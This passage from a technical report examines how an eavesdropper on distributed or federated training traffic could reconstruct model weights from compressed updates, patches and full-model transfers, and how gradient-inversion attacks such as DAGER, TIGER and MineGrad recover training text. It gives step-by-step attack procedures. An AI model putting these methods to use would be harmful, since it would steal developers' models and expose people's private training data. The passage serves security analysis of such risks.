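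If a client sends only the difference between its trained model and the model it received, it keeps some protection even from an eavesdropper who intercepts every message it sends. Suppose the server sends out a weight of 1.00. The tapped client trains it to 0.90 and another client trains it to 0.70, so the server's average is 0.80. In the next round, the tapped client trains the weight from 0.80 to 0.75. The client has sent differences of −0.10 and −0.05. An eavesdropper who adds these to the starting weight of 1.00 gets 0.85 instead of 0.75. She missed the drop from 0.90 to 0.80, which came from averaging in the other client's weight and reached the tapped client over the downlink.

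Let rₜ be the part of this mismatch between server and client that she fails to estimate in round t, and let e₀ be the error in her starting weights. With γ = 1, the protection is

p(1 − p) Σ‖rₜ‖² + ‖e₀ + p Σ rₜ‖².

The client's own messages don't appear in the formula, because she has them all. If the client takes part in every round, as sites in a shared training run normally do, then p = 1 and the first term disappears.

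Maity and Chakrabarti tested this on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with eight clients sharing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 30 rounds, and the eavesdropper intercepted half of the messages. In place of each message she missed, she used half of the last update she had, and she assumed throughout that the mismatch was zero. The client's model classified 55 to 63 percent of test images correctly. Her estimate of the model was right on about 10 percent when she started from zeros, which is no better than chance, and on 20 to 30 percent when she started from the client's real weights. When all eight clients took part in every round, her estimate's accuracy settled at about 12 percent. Intercepting every message raised it only to about 13 percent.

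They also compared sending differences with sending whole models with noise added for privacy. The eavesdropper reconstructed training images from the messages, then tested her copy of the model on those images. The noisy whole models scored 13 to 38 percent, and her estimate from the differences scored less than 1 percent. This comparison is harder to interpret because the reconstructed images were poor and differed between the two cases.

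The protection depends on no one reading the downlink. In this setting, the server sends each selected client the whole current model. Anyone who reads both that message and the client's reply can add them to get the client's exact model, without knowing the starting weights or any earlier message.

If the server sends back only the change in its model, an eavesdropper who reads both directions knows every mismatch, so every rₜ is zero. The formula then reduces to ‖e₀‖², the squared error in her starting weights, so the model is protected only if those weights are secret. She could get the same result without the downlink if she tapped every client's uplink and computed the server's average herself.

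For training across sites, the result therefore covers a fairly narrow case, in which a tap picks up only one site's outgoing contributions. This could happen, since long-distance cables usually carry each direction on a separate fiber. But in a ring all-reduce, even a tap on one direction picks up most of the finished average.

### Transfers of the whole model

Training systems also send complete copies of the weights from time to time, and an interceptor who can read one no longer needs the starting weights or any messages missed before it. The first copy may be sent before training begins, because all replicas must start with identical weights. The sites can generate these from a shared random seed, or one machine can send its weights to the others, as PyTorch's standard data-parallel software does by default.

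Some designs resend the exact weights on a schedule. In Reddy's simulation, the hub does this every ten rounds, so an eavesdropper who arrives late or misses a message waits at most ten rounds for the next copy. She doesn't need the momentum either, because the hub sends finished updates.

Other designs send weights as part of normal training. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, sends fragments of the weights, so a gap in a recording of them lasts at most 24 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a variant in which sites mix their weights from the previous round as well as their latest pseudo-gradients. The replicas are never exactly equal, but they stay close, so a copy of any one would be nearly as good as a copy of another.

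When a new or returning learner in Decoupled DiLoCo fetches its full copy, the procedure works as follows.

1. The returning learner connects to the synchronizer and waits for the next fragment update, which carries a step count.
2. It sends this step count to a healthy learner and asks for a copy.
3. Once the healthy learner has reached the same point, it sends its weights and AdamW averages.
4. The returning learner stores all fragment updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards.

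An eavesdropper who reads this traffic can follow the same steps and end up with the same model. The two learners may be far apart, so the copy can easily cross a long-distance link.

Such transfers could be frequent in a run that borrows spare computing power, because every learner that joins needs its own copy of the weights. In one set of experiments, the Decoupled DiLoCo team kept four learners running throughout and at times used as many as 16, to imitate computers that are free only at certain hours. Conventional data-parallel training also needs to send a copy to any replica added partway through.

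The outer momentum stays with the synchronizer and isn't part of a learner's weights and AdamW averages, but it is saved in checkpoints, the backups from which a run can restart after a serious failure. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer saves the common weights and the outer optimizer's state, and each learner saves its own weights and AdamW averages. If the checkpoints are stored at another site and the eavesdropper can read the connection to it, one checkpoint gives her everything she needs to resume an exact replay.

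## Does compressing or splitting the updates hide the weights?

Compressing the updates does not hide the shared model. Every site has to build the next version from the compressed messages, so an eavesdropper who can read them can build it too. Splitting the updates into pieces can leave gaps in her copy only if some pieces travel by a route she hasn't tapped.

### How sites shrink an update

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. In the encoding that Reddy simulated, each block of 32 values shares one 8-bit scale, and each value keeps only its sign and a few bits for its size relative to that scale. If each value keeps 4 bits including the sign, the shared scale brings the average to 4.25 bits per value, instead of the usual 16.

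Top-k sparsification sends only the largest values, along with their positions, and treats the others as zero. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) sent as few as 32 of every 4,096 values.

Low-rank compression approximates the update to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and sends only those. The update to an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million values, while two 8,192 × 32 matrices have about 524,000 in total, 128 times fewer.

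With error feedback, each site keeps the part of its update that these methods leave out and adds it to the next update. Suppose two weights, A and B, have pseudo-gradients of 0.10 and 0.04 in every round, and the site can send only one value per round.

| Round | Kept from before plus new update (A, B) | Sent | Kept for later (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.04 | A: 0.10 | 0, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.08 | A: 0.10 | 0, 0.08 |
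| 3 | 0.10, 0.12 | B: 0.12 | 0.10, 0 |

B's small changes arrive late and all at once. Sarfi and colleagues also shrink the kept part by 5 percent each round, so old unsent changes gradually fade. Their method, SparseLoCo, combines error feedback with top-k sparsification and 2-bit quantization. For a model with 512 million weights, it cut each site's message from 512 MB with DiLoCo to 17 MB, and the final loss was slightly lower (2.70 compared with 2.76). Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B.

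### Every site decodes the same update

In SparseLoCo, n sites compute the next common weights as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α(c₁ + … + cₙ)/n,

where cᵢ is site i's message after decoding and α is the outer learning rate. The sites' true pseudo-gradients don't appear in this formula. Whatever the compression removed from the messages is therefore missing from the model as well, and the eavesdropper doesn't need it. The messages also contain what she needs to decode them, such as the table of four values that the 2-bit codes stand for. The leftovers that a site keeps for error feedback affect the common model only once the site sends them, and then she can read them.

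Compression does hide detail about each site's own update. With uncompressed messages, she could work out the private model that each site had reached just before an exchange, and with SparseLoCo she gets only a rough idea of it. That is a small loss to her if she wants the trained model, which is the common one. (Whether the missing detail protects the training data is a separate question.)

An eavesdropper must also leave the distortion from compression uncorrected. In one of Reddy's tests, on a language model of 70 million weights, a 1-bit code shrank every update to 0.64 of its proper length. The sites trained with the shortened updates, so correcting the length would give her the wrong weights.

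A developer could try to keep a more accurate copy of the model that nobody can compute from the messages, but Reddy's simulation shows how this can harm training. The hub sent each update back to the sites in a 4-bit code and applied the exact update to its own model, while the sites applied the rounded one. An eavesdropper could have followed the sites' replicas but not the hub's model. The replicas and the hub's model drifted apart, and the loss was 1.8 percent higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86 percent higher after 640. The extra loss disappeared when the hub applied the update as the sites decoded it.

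This toy task used a network of only 22,000 parameters, so the 86 percent figure is weak evidence of how much a language model would degrade. The cause of the damage is more general. Each new pseudo-gradient came from weights that the hub no longer had, and the mismatch grew with every round.

The eavesdropper might be unable to decode the updates if decoding depended on a secret the sites had agreed on in advance. For example, the sites could choose which values to send at random instead of by size, and generate the positions from a shared secret seed. They could then leave the positions out of the messages, and the eavesdropper would see a list of numbers without knowing which weights they belong to. But the seed then acts as an encryption key, and ordinary encryption would protect the messages more reliably.

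Compression also changes what an eavesdropper needs to record. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum because error feedback serves a similar purpose within each site. If she starts late but obtains a correct copy of the weights, she can follow the updates from there without the momentum history that DiLoCo requires.

In a ring, however, she may miss more. Sarfi and colleagues assume that sites pass their sparse messages around the ring whole, without adding them up. The link from site 0 to site 1 then carries every site's message except site 1's, so a single tap there misses one site's entire contribution, which can affect weights anywhere in the model. In an ordinary all-reduce, a single tap misses the finished average for one part of the model. A second tap on any other link supplies the missing message.

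Errors in her recording may also matter more, because one wrong bit in a shared scale distorts 32 values at once. In Reddy's simulation, an error rate of one in a million on the scale bits ruined the training of the 70-million-weight model. She could normally use a digital link's error checks to identify damaged packets, but she can't ask the sender to repeat them.

### Patches in reinforcement learning

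In reinforcement learning, the broadcasts to inference machines can be compressed heavily without loss. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the weights keep the same 16-bit value from one training step to the next, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Nearly every weight receives a gradient, but the learning rate is so low that a step moves a weight by only about 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes, which takes around 13 steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small movements add up.

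This is why the PULSE system can replace a 14 GB broadcast with an exact patch of about 140 MB that contains only the positions and new values of the changed weights.

PULSE also shrinks the pseudo-gradients that trainers exchange with each other, from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB for a 7-billion-weight model. Each trainer sends only the entries large enough to change a 16-bit weight and keeps the rest for error feedback. All the trainers apply the same average, so an eavesdropper can follow them as she would in DiLoCo. The resulting models did as well on math problems as models trained with DiLoCo.

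Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same pattern in larger models. In a model of 30 billion weights, 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same at each update, under five reinforcement learning setups. Across models of 8 to 671 billion weights, the figure was at least 98 percent. They checked the rebuilt weights of the 30-billion-weight model at every update over 500 steps, and all matched bit for bit.

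If a share ρ of a model's N weights changed, the patch takes 6ρN bytes, because each changed weight needs two bytes for its value and four for its position. The full model takes 2N bytes, so the patch is 1/(3ρ) times smaller, or about 54 times smaller if 0.62 percent of the weights changed. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values makes the patch about 100 times smaller than the full model.

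An eavesdropper therefore has much less to record. For the 7-billion-weight model, 400 full broadcasts total 5.6 TB, and 400 patches total 56 GB. But a patch is almost useless without the previous weights because it contains only about 1 percent of the model, whereas any full broadcast contains all of it.

Collecting patches until they cover the whole model would be slow, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that, after ten updates, about three quarters of the weights in each new patch had already changed in an earlier one. By that point, the patches together would have covered only about 2 to 4 percent of the model. They would also contain mostly small weights, since a large weight has to move further before its 16-bit value changes.

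If she does have the previous weights, missing a patch harms her copy less than missing one of DiLoCo's messages. A PULSE patch contains new values, so if she misses one, the affected weights in her copy are slightly out of date until they next change. Some systems instead send differences to add to the old weights, so a missed message leaves an error that later messages don't correct. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports testing one such system between the United States and Canada, and describes a 202 MB message for a model of 8 billion weights.

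Miahi and Belilovsky also sent a full copy of the weights every 50 steps. The coding company Cursor used a similar system to train Composer 2, a model with about a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training machines uploaded a few gigabytes of changes per step to shared cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights.

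Fireworks AI, which ran the inference for Composer 2, describes the method in *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*. In its example, a full copy is 1,024 GiB and the average patch is 20.3 GiB, and using patches cuts the traffic over 50 steps by about 94 percent. That saving is consistent with sending two full copies and 48 patches. If the full copies were evenly spaced, an eavesdropper would wait at most 25 steps for one, and about half that on average.

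The format of the patches can help or hinder her. Each SparseRL-Sync message lists the names and shapes of the weight matrices it updates, so she can read much of the architecture directly. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system that converts the positions to the receiving machine's layout before sending them, so she would also have to know how that machine arranges its weights.

Patches like these depend on the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, pre-training uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, so far more of the 16-bit values would change at each step. Making messages very sparse in pre-training therefore requires leaving out real changes, as SparseLoCo does.

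### Fragments sent in turn and weights stored in shards

Streaming DiLoCo sends updates for one fragment of the model at a time and covers the whole model in each cycle, so an eavesdropper who records a full cycle has an update for every weight. She can replay each fragment separately. If she misses one, the errors affect only the weights in that fragment, though those may be spread over several layers.

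She also has to know which weights belong to which fragment, but this may be easy to work out. Douillard and colleagues build fragments from regularly spaced layers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* instead describes sorting the weight matrices by size, then putting each in turn into the fragment that is smallest so far. Anyone who knows the architecture and the number of fragments can reproduce this assignment.

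Fully sharded training divides the stored weights between machines instead of dividing the updates over time. A machine needs a layer's complete weights to compute with it, so it gathers the missing shares from the others, usually once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Unlike pipeline parallelism, this sends the weights themselves over the network.

If two sites each stored half of a 100-billion-weight model, each would have to fetch the other's 100 GB for every pass. Someone who tapped the link in both directions would have the whole model after one pass, without needing the starting weights. But each fetch would take 160 seconds at 5 gigabits per second, so developers have a strong reason to keep this traffic inside a site. Douillard and colleagues sharded each replica across machines that were close together and sent only pseudo-gradients between replicas.

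### Sending fragments over separate links

A developer could send different fragments over different links, so a single tap catches only some of them. How much this helps depends on what the messages contain and on whether each fragment always takes the same link. The table shows what an eavesdropper gets if she has the starting weights and taps one of four links that carry equal traffic.

| Messages contain | Each fragment keeps to one link | Fragments switch links at random |
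|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-gradients | Every update for a quarter of the weights, none for the rest | About a quarter of the updates for every weight |
| Weights | Current values for a quarter of the weights | Eventually the whole model, with some parts out of date |

Switching links at random protects pseudo-gradients well but weights badly. An eavesdropper collecting pseudo-gradients misses most of the updates to every weight, and the resulting errors don't correct themselves. But if the weights themselves are sent in 24 fragments, each once per round, she has a 93 percent chance of catching every fragment at least once within 20 rounds.

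If each fragment always travels over the same link, she recovers a quarter of the weights exactly. For a model trained from scratch, that quarter is unlikely to work on its own, because each layer relies on the output of the ones before it. If the model was fine-tuned from a published one, the quarter could be more useful, since she could fill in the rest with the published weights.

The links would also have to be physically separate. Two fibers in the same cable give little protection against someone with access to it, and all of a site's links meet at the site, where an attacker who compromised one router could read everything. Composer 2's training machines each uploaded their own share of the changes, but every inference cluster had to download all the shares, so a tap on one cluster's connection would have captured the complete patch.

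Developers don't necessarily need several links for speed, either. In Reddy's simulation, a single wavelength of light on a 1,000 km fiber carries about 150 billion values per second at 5 bits each. At that rate, sending a complete update for a 100-billion-weight model takes less than a second, so a developer with such a link would need extra routes mainly for reliability or secrecy.

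## How can training data be recovered from a gradient?

Each gradient is computed from particular training examples, and someone who can read it can sometimes reconstruct the text or images in those examples. Researchers call this gradient inversion and have mostly studied it in federated learning, where the attacker is usually the server, which follows the protocol but examines the updates participants send. An eavesdropper who intercepts traffic to the server has the same updates, and Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat the server and the eavesdropper as one threat in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*.

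### Why a gradient contains its input

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. With two inputs, one output of such a layer is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where b is the bias, an adjustable number that doesn't depend on the input. Let δ be the output error, meaning how fast the loss changes as the output changes. Raising w₁ slightly raises the output by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁. In the same way, the gradient for w₂ is δx₂, and the gradient for b is just δ. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient cancels δ and leaves the input.

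For example, suppose the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the bias is 0.1, and the input is (2, 3). The output is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the target is 1.5 and the loss is the squared difference, then δ = 2 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −2. The weight gradient is (−4, −6) and the bias gradient is −2. An attacker can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input, (2, 3), without knowing the weights.

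Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021, *Fidel*) point out that this also works on the change in the weights after an ordinary gradient step, because the learning rate cancels too. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, and each gives another copy of the input, so the attacker can still recover the input if some copies are lost. Many language models leave out the biases, however, and without a bias the attacker knows only that the input is some multiple of (−4, −6).

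Inputs are harder to recover from a batch because the gradients of its examples are added together. Suppose the batch also contains the input (6, 1), with an output error of −6. The combined weight gradient is (−4 − 36, −6 − 6) = (−40, −12), and the combined bias gradient is −8. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (5, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. Another output of the same layer would have different errors and give a different mixture, such as (4, 2) if the two errors were equal.

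An attacker can easily separate some mixtures. Many image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero, and an output at zero receives no gradient. If an output is positive for only one image in the batch, division recovers that image. Enthoven and Al-Ars recovered an average of 20 out of 30 images this way from a small network. In a language model, every token is a separate input to the linear layers, so even a single sentence produces a mixture.

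### Guessing the data until the gradients agree

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced a more general method, gradient matching, in 2019. The attacker needs a copy of the model with its current weights and proceeds as follows.

1. She makes up a random input x′ and a random label y′ (the correct answer for that input).
2. She computes the gradient ∇W′ that this made-up example would produce.
3. She measures its squared distance from the real gradient, ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖².
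4. She calculates how the distance would change if she altered each number in x′ and y′, adjusts them to reduce it, and returns to step 2.

This works like ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data changes. In the example above, the real gradient was (−4, −6) for the weights and −2 for the bias. If she guesses the input (1, 1) and the right target, her gradient is (−2.2, −2.2) for the weights and −2.2 for the bias, and its squared distance from the real gradient is about 17.7. The distance falls to zero when her guess reaches the real input, (2, 3).

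Text adds a difficulty because the attacker can't adjust a word slightly. Instead, she adjusts the vectors that represent the tokens, then replaces each one with the token whose vector is nearest. The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with three sentences from a conference website. Starting from random tokens, they had recovered the words "annual conference" in one sentence after 20 rounds and almost all of that sentence after 30.

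The method's accuracy drops quickly as the amount of text grows. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tested two later versions of it on GPT-2 using ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words between the recovered text and the original. A perfect score is 100. LAMP, which uses a separate language model to favor plausible sentences, scored 73 on a single short sentence but only 13 on a batch of four. TAG, which gives more weight to the layers nearest the input, scored 7 on a single sentence.

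Some researchers doubt that gradient matching can get much further. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many different inputs produce similar gradients when models are deep and batches are large, and that most reported progress came from easier test conditions or extra information. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, had already found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions. The original experiments partly support this criticism, since the researchers altered their image classifier to make it easier to invert. But newer attacks on text can test every possible token, because a model's vocabulary is fixed, rather than relying on matching the whole gradient.

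### Reading tokens from the embedding table

The simplest of these methods uses the input embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To process a token, the model looks up its row. A row that the model never looked up has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero. For token v, the gradient of its row is

∂L/∂E_v = Σ ∂L/∂eᵢ, summed over the positions i where token v appears,

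where L is the loss and eᵢ is the vector looked up at position i. The non-zero rows therefore list the tokens in the batch, although not their order. The attacker doesn't need the weights for this. She only has to know which part of the gradient belongs to the table and which token each row stands for.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 128 short texts. They identified 866 of the 921 different tokens, with no false positives. Many of the missing tokens may have appeared only at the end of a text. The model predicts the last token but never takes it as input, so that token's row in the embedding gradient stays at zero.

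Some models, such as GPT-2, Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 model, use the same table for input and output. At the output, the model compares its final vector with every row of the table to get a probability for each next token. Training pushes the correct token's row towards that vector and all the other rows away from it, so almost every row has a gradient, whether or not its token appeared in the text.

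An attacker can still look for rows with unusually large gradients, as *Decepticons* (2022) suggests. When Shrikanth and colleagues took the 4,096 rows of GPT-2 with the largest gradients, these included 875 of the 906 tokens in the batch, but about four fifths of the rows were for tokens that weren't in it. The list is still useful because it narrows the candidates from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

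Developers can also freeze the embedding table during fine-tuning, so it has no gradient. Feng and colleagues note that newer attacks get around this by using other layers.

### DAGER: testing each token against the gradient

DAGER uses the gradients of the first two attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. Each attention layer begins with several linear layers, one of which multiplies the token vectors by a matrix called W_Q. If Z holds one row for each token in the batch and Q = ZW_Q is the result, then

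∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ × ∂L/∂Q.

This is the rule from the two-number example, error times input, written for many tokens at once. Every column of the gradient is a mixture of the token vectors. The attacker can't read the vectors directly from the mixtures, but she can check whether a given vector could have contributed to them.

Suppose a model represents the tokens "cat" as (1, 2, 0), "sat" as (0, 1, 1) and "dog" as (2, 0, 1), and a batch contains only "cat" and "sat". One column of the gradient might be cat + 2 × sat = (1, 4, 2), and another might be 3 × cat − sat = (3, 5, −1). The attacker sees only these two columns. Both lie in the plane 2x − y + z = 0, as does every other mixture of "cat" and "sat". She then checks whether each token in the vocabulary lies in that plane. "Cat" does, because 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and so does "sat", because 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. "Dog" does not, because 4 − 0 + 1 = 5.

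In a real model, the plane becomes a subspace called the span of the gradient. If the batch has b tokens and the hidden dimension is d, the span has at most b dimensions. When b is smaller than d, a vector from outside the batch almost never falls inside the span by chance. If the token vectors fill all d dimensions, which happens easily with large batches, every candidate passes and the test is useless. The test also assumes that the errors in ∂L/∂Q are varied enough for the mixtures to cover the whole span, which Petrov and colleagues say holds in practice. To allow for rounding errors, they accept any vector closer to the span than a small threshold, which is 0.00001 for the first layer.

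The attacker still has to put the tokens that pass in the right order. In models that read from left to right, the vector entering the second attention layer at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the attacker can build sentences one token at a time.

1. She tests the whole vocabulary against the first layer's gradient and keeps the tokens that pass.
2. She runs each of these through the first layer as if it began a sentence, and tests the resulting vector against the second layer's gradient.
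3. She extends every beginning that passes with each token from step 1, and tests the vector at the new position.
4. She repeats step 3 until no sentence can grow any further.

If the text was "the cat sat", "the cat" passes at step 3 and "the sat" fails. The token "sat" was in the batch, but its second-layer vector is different when it comes directly after "the".

One example used a batch of 32 sentences, containing 391 tokens, on GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768. The first test reduced the vocabulary to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second left only the 32 real ones. Across three sets of short sentences, batches of 32 gave average ROUGE-1 scores of 98 to 100. With Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights and a hidden dimension of 4,096, batches of 128 sentences still scored above 98. Larger models are easier to attack in this respect because a larger hidden dimension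 lets the span test handle more tokens. The Llama 2 attacks took about 1.6 to 5.2 hours per batch on a single GPU.

DAGER doesn't need embedding gradients, sentence lengths or any assumptions about the text's content, so much of the earlier criticism of gradient matching doesn't apply to it. It works much less well on models such as BERT, in which every token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to try complete sentences instead of building them token by token.

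### TIGER: searching for the closest vector

DAGER's strict threshold makes it fragile, because slight noise can push the correct tokens outside the limit, and then the attacker recovers nothing. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same spans but looks for the vector closest to them. For each position in the text, the attacker places a random vector after the tokens she has already recovered, runs the sequence through up to 15 layers, and adds up the vector's squared distances from the spans of those layers. She adjusts the vector to reduce this total, then picks the nearest token. She repeats the search from 500 starting points and keeps the best result.

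Kalikman and colleagues tested both attacks on Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, using sequences of 16 tokens. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the gradient. The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Noise σ | Attack | 1 sequence | 2 sequences | 4 sequences | 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DAGER | 93.7 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 85.8 |
| 0 | TIGER | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
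| 0.00001 | DAGER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | TIGER | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.001 | DAGER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | TIGER | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Rounding has a similar effect to noise, and sites often exchange gradients at 16 bits. Storing the gradients in BF16 lowered TIGER's score for four sequences only from 99.1 to 94.5, but it lowered DAGER's to zero. In the earlier tests, DAGER scored above 99 on two Llama models at 16-bit precision. The difference may come from the models, the thresholds or the exact number format, since BF16 keeps fewer digits than the other common 16-bit format. Because TIGER can succeed where DAGER fails, a failed DAGER attack doesn't show that a gradient is safe.

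TIGER still relies on the span, so the number of tokens in the batch must again be smaller than the hidden dimension. The batches in the table contain at most 128 tokens. The attacker must also know how many sequences the batch contains and how long each one is.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and attacks that alter the model

Many developers fine-tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction. Each adapted matrix becomes W₀ + AB, where A is d × r, B is r × d, and the rank r is much smaller than d. The participants send gradients only for A and B. The embedding table normally stays frozen, so the attacker can't read tokens from the rows of its gradient.

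DAGER can use the gradient of A instead, but only if there are fewer tokens than the rank r. Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 with r = 256 and batches of four short texts. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that ranks usually range from 1 to 64, so in ordinary use this attack would often fail on anything longer than a sentence or two.

MineGrad overcomes the limit, but it requires a dishonest server that sends participants a sabotaged version of the model before training begins.

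1. The server gives every position in the text a distinctive pattern of very large numbers, which the model adds to the token there.
2. It sets the weights of most layers so that the token vectors pass through almost unchanged.
3. It sets up the adapters so that each column in the gradient of one adapter matrix responds strongly to a single position.
4. When a participant returns its gradient, each of those columns is close to a multiple of one token's vector. The server rescales it, subtracts the position pattern and looks up the token.

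A rank-4 adapter can expose four tokens, so the server uses four layers to recover 16. Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly from several models with rank-4 adapters. With 64 texts in a batch, they recovered 41.6 to 52.2 percent of the tokens, depending on the data set.

A passive eavesdropper can't carry out this attack, because it depends on changing the model that participants receive. Gradient matching, DAGER and TIGER need only a copy of the messages. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that attacks by malicious servers can extract far more than passive ones, but that participants may discover them by inspecting the model. The sabotaged MineGrad model would also perform badly, but the server needs only one round, so a participant might notice too late.

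Active attacks make most sense when the participants don't trust the server. A company that runs all the sites already has the data and has no reason to sabotage its own model. An outsider might try to replace the model in transit, but would have to break into the system and alter its messages as well as read them. The MineGrad results are therefore little help in judging how well LoRA protects data from someone who only listens.

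### What the attacker has to know

The passive attacks depend on four conditions, to different degrees.

| Method | Weights needed | Exact gradient? | Limit on the amount of text | Other useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero embedding rows | None | Zeros must stay zero | None, but the list grows with the batch | The vocabulary; separate input and output tables |
| Gradient matching | The whole model | Preferably | A few short sequences in the GPT-2 tests | Labels, lengths, plausible wording |
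| DAGER | Embedding table and first layer | Very nearly | Fewer tokens than the hidden dimension | The vocabulary |
| TIGER | Embedding table and up to 15 layers | Tolerates some noise | Fewer tokens than the hidden dimension | Number and length of sequences; typical token vectors |

The factors in the last column can make a large difference. In one of TIGER's tests with noise, the attacker scored 54.9 when she chose starting vectors that resembled those of typical text, and 24.3 when she used unstructured random vectors. Labels matter even more for LAMP, which assumes that the attacker knows them. In next-token prediction the labels are the text itself, shifted by one position, so an attacker who knew them would already have the text. When Kalikman and colleagues removed this assumption, LAMP recovered nothing, even from one sequence.

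The limits on text and precision are serious obstacles to recovering data from training across sites. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 samples, but a single step of large-scale training uses millions of tokens, and a DiLoCo pseudo-gradient combines hundreds of such steps.

The first condition, knowing the weights, is easy to meet in federated learning because every participant receives them. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who may obtain the gradients by eavesdropping, and assumes she always knows the architecture and current weights. This is a large assumption for a private run between data centers. Without the weights, an eavesdropper can still list tokens from a separate input table, but she can't run gradient matching, DAGER or TIGER.

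Recovering the weights therefore helps an eavesdropper recover the data. If she replays a run with ordinary gradients, she has the weights θₜ₋₁ just before she applies the gradient from step t. The sites computed that gradient at exactly those weights, so she has the model she needs to try to invert it. If her copy of the weights is wrong because she missed messages or guessed the starting point, the errors will also affect her attempts to recover data. They would probably act like noise, moving the correct token vectors away from the spans. DAGER would be very sensitive to this and TIGER less so, but it is unclear how much error either could tolerate.

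She can also store the gradients during the run and invert them later, once she obtains the weights. For example, if she can work backwards from a published final model to the earlier weights, she could try to recover text from gradients she recorded months before. Keeping the weights secret during training would only have delayed the attack.

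## Do large batches and many workers hide individual examples?

Averaging gradients over a batch hides individual examples poorly if the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension, and much better if it has far more. The best recent attacks recover text from batches with a few times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, while a large pretraining batch can have hundreds of times as many. Spreading the work over many sites helps only because it usually puts more text into the average.

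### Why more text is harder to separate

When sites average the gradients of 1,000 sequences, each sequence contributes a thousandth of its own gradient to the result. Any noise then obscures individual sequences more, because the noise stays the same size while each sequence's share shrinks.

DAGER and TIGER face a more definite limit because both rely on the span of the gradient. If a batch has b tokens and the model has hidden dimension d, the attention gradient they use satisfies

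rank(∂L/∂W_Q) ≤ min(b, d).

The rank is the number of independent directions in the matrix. In the earlier example, "cat" and "sat" spanned only a plane, so "dog" failed the test. If the batch also contains "dog", the three vectors span the whole three-dimensional space. Every vector then passes, so the attacker learns nothing from the test.

According to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, an attacker below the limit can usually read the number of images in a batch directly from the gradient's rank, if the gradient contains no noise. If noise forces her to guess the number, guessing somewhat too high generally doesn't hurt the attack.

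Petrov and colleagues encountered the limit when they tested DAGER on GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768. The table shows DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores.

| Data set | 32 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (example sentences from linguistics) | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews) | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentences) | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |

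The same batches all scored at least 97.9 on Llama 2, which has a larger hidden dimension. The number of sentences matters here only because it affects the total number of tokens. DAGER also perfectly recovered a single 512-token text from GPT-2.

The span test cannot exactly recover a batch that has more tokens than the hidden dimension, and Petrov and colleagues call exact recovery "unachievable" beyond that size. But the test uses only one matrix from the gradient, which contains much more information, and newer attacks use some of the rest.

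### Recovering text above the limit

SOMP, the attack Li and Li published in March 2026, replaces the strict test with a ranking, then searches for a set of sentences that explains the gradient.

1. The attacker scores every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of each attention head (attention layers divide their work among several heads, each with its own slice of W_Q). She keeps the 1,000 to 3,000 or so most plausible tokens.
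2. She builds candidate sentences from these tokens, preferring sentences that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
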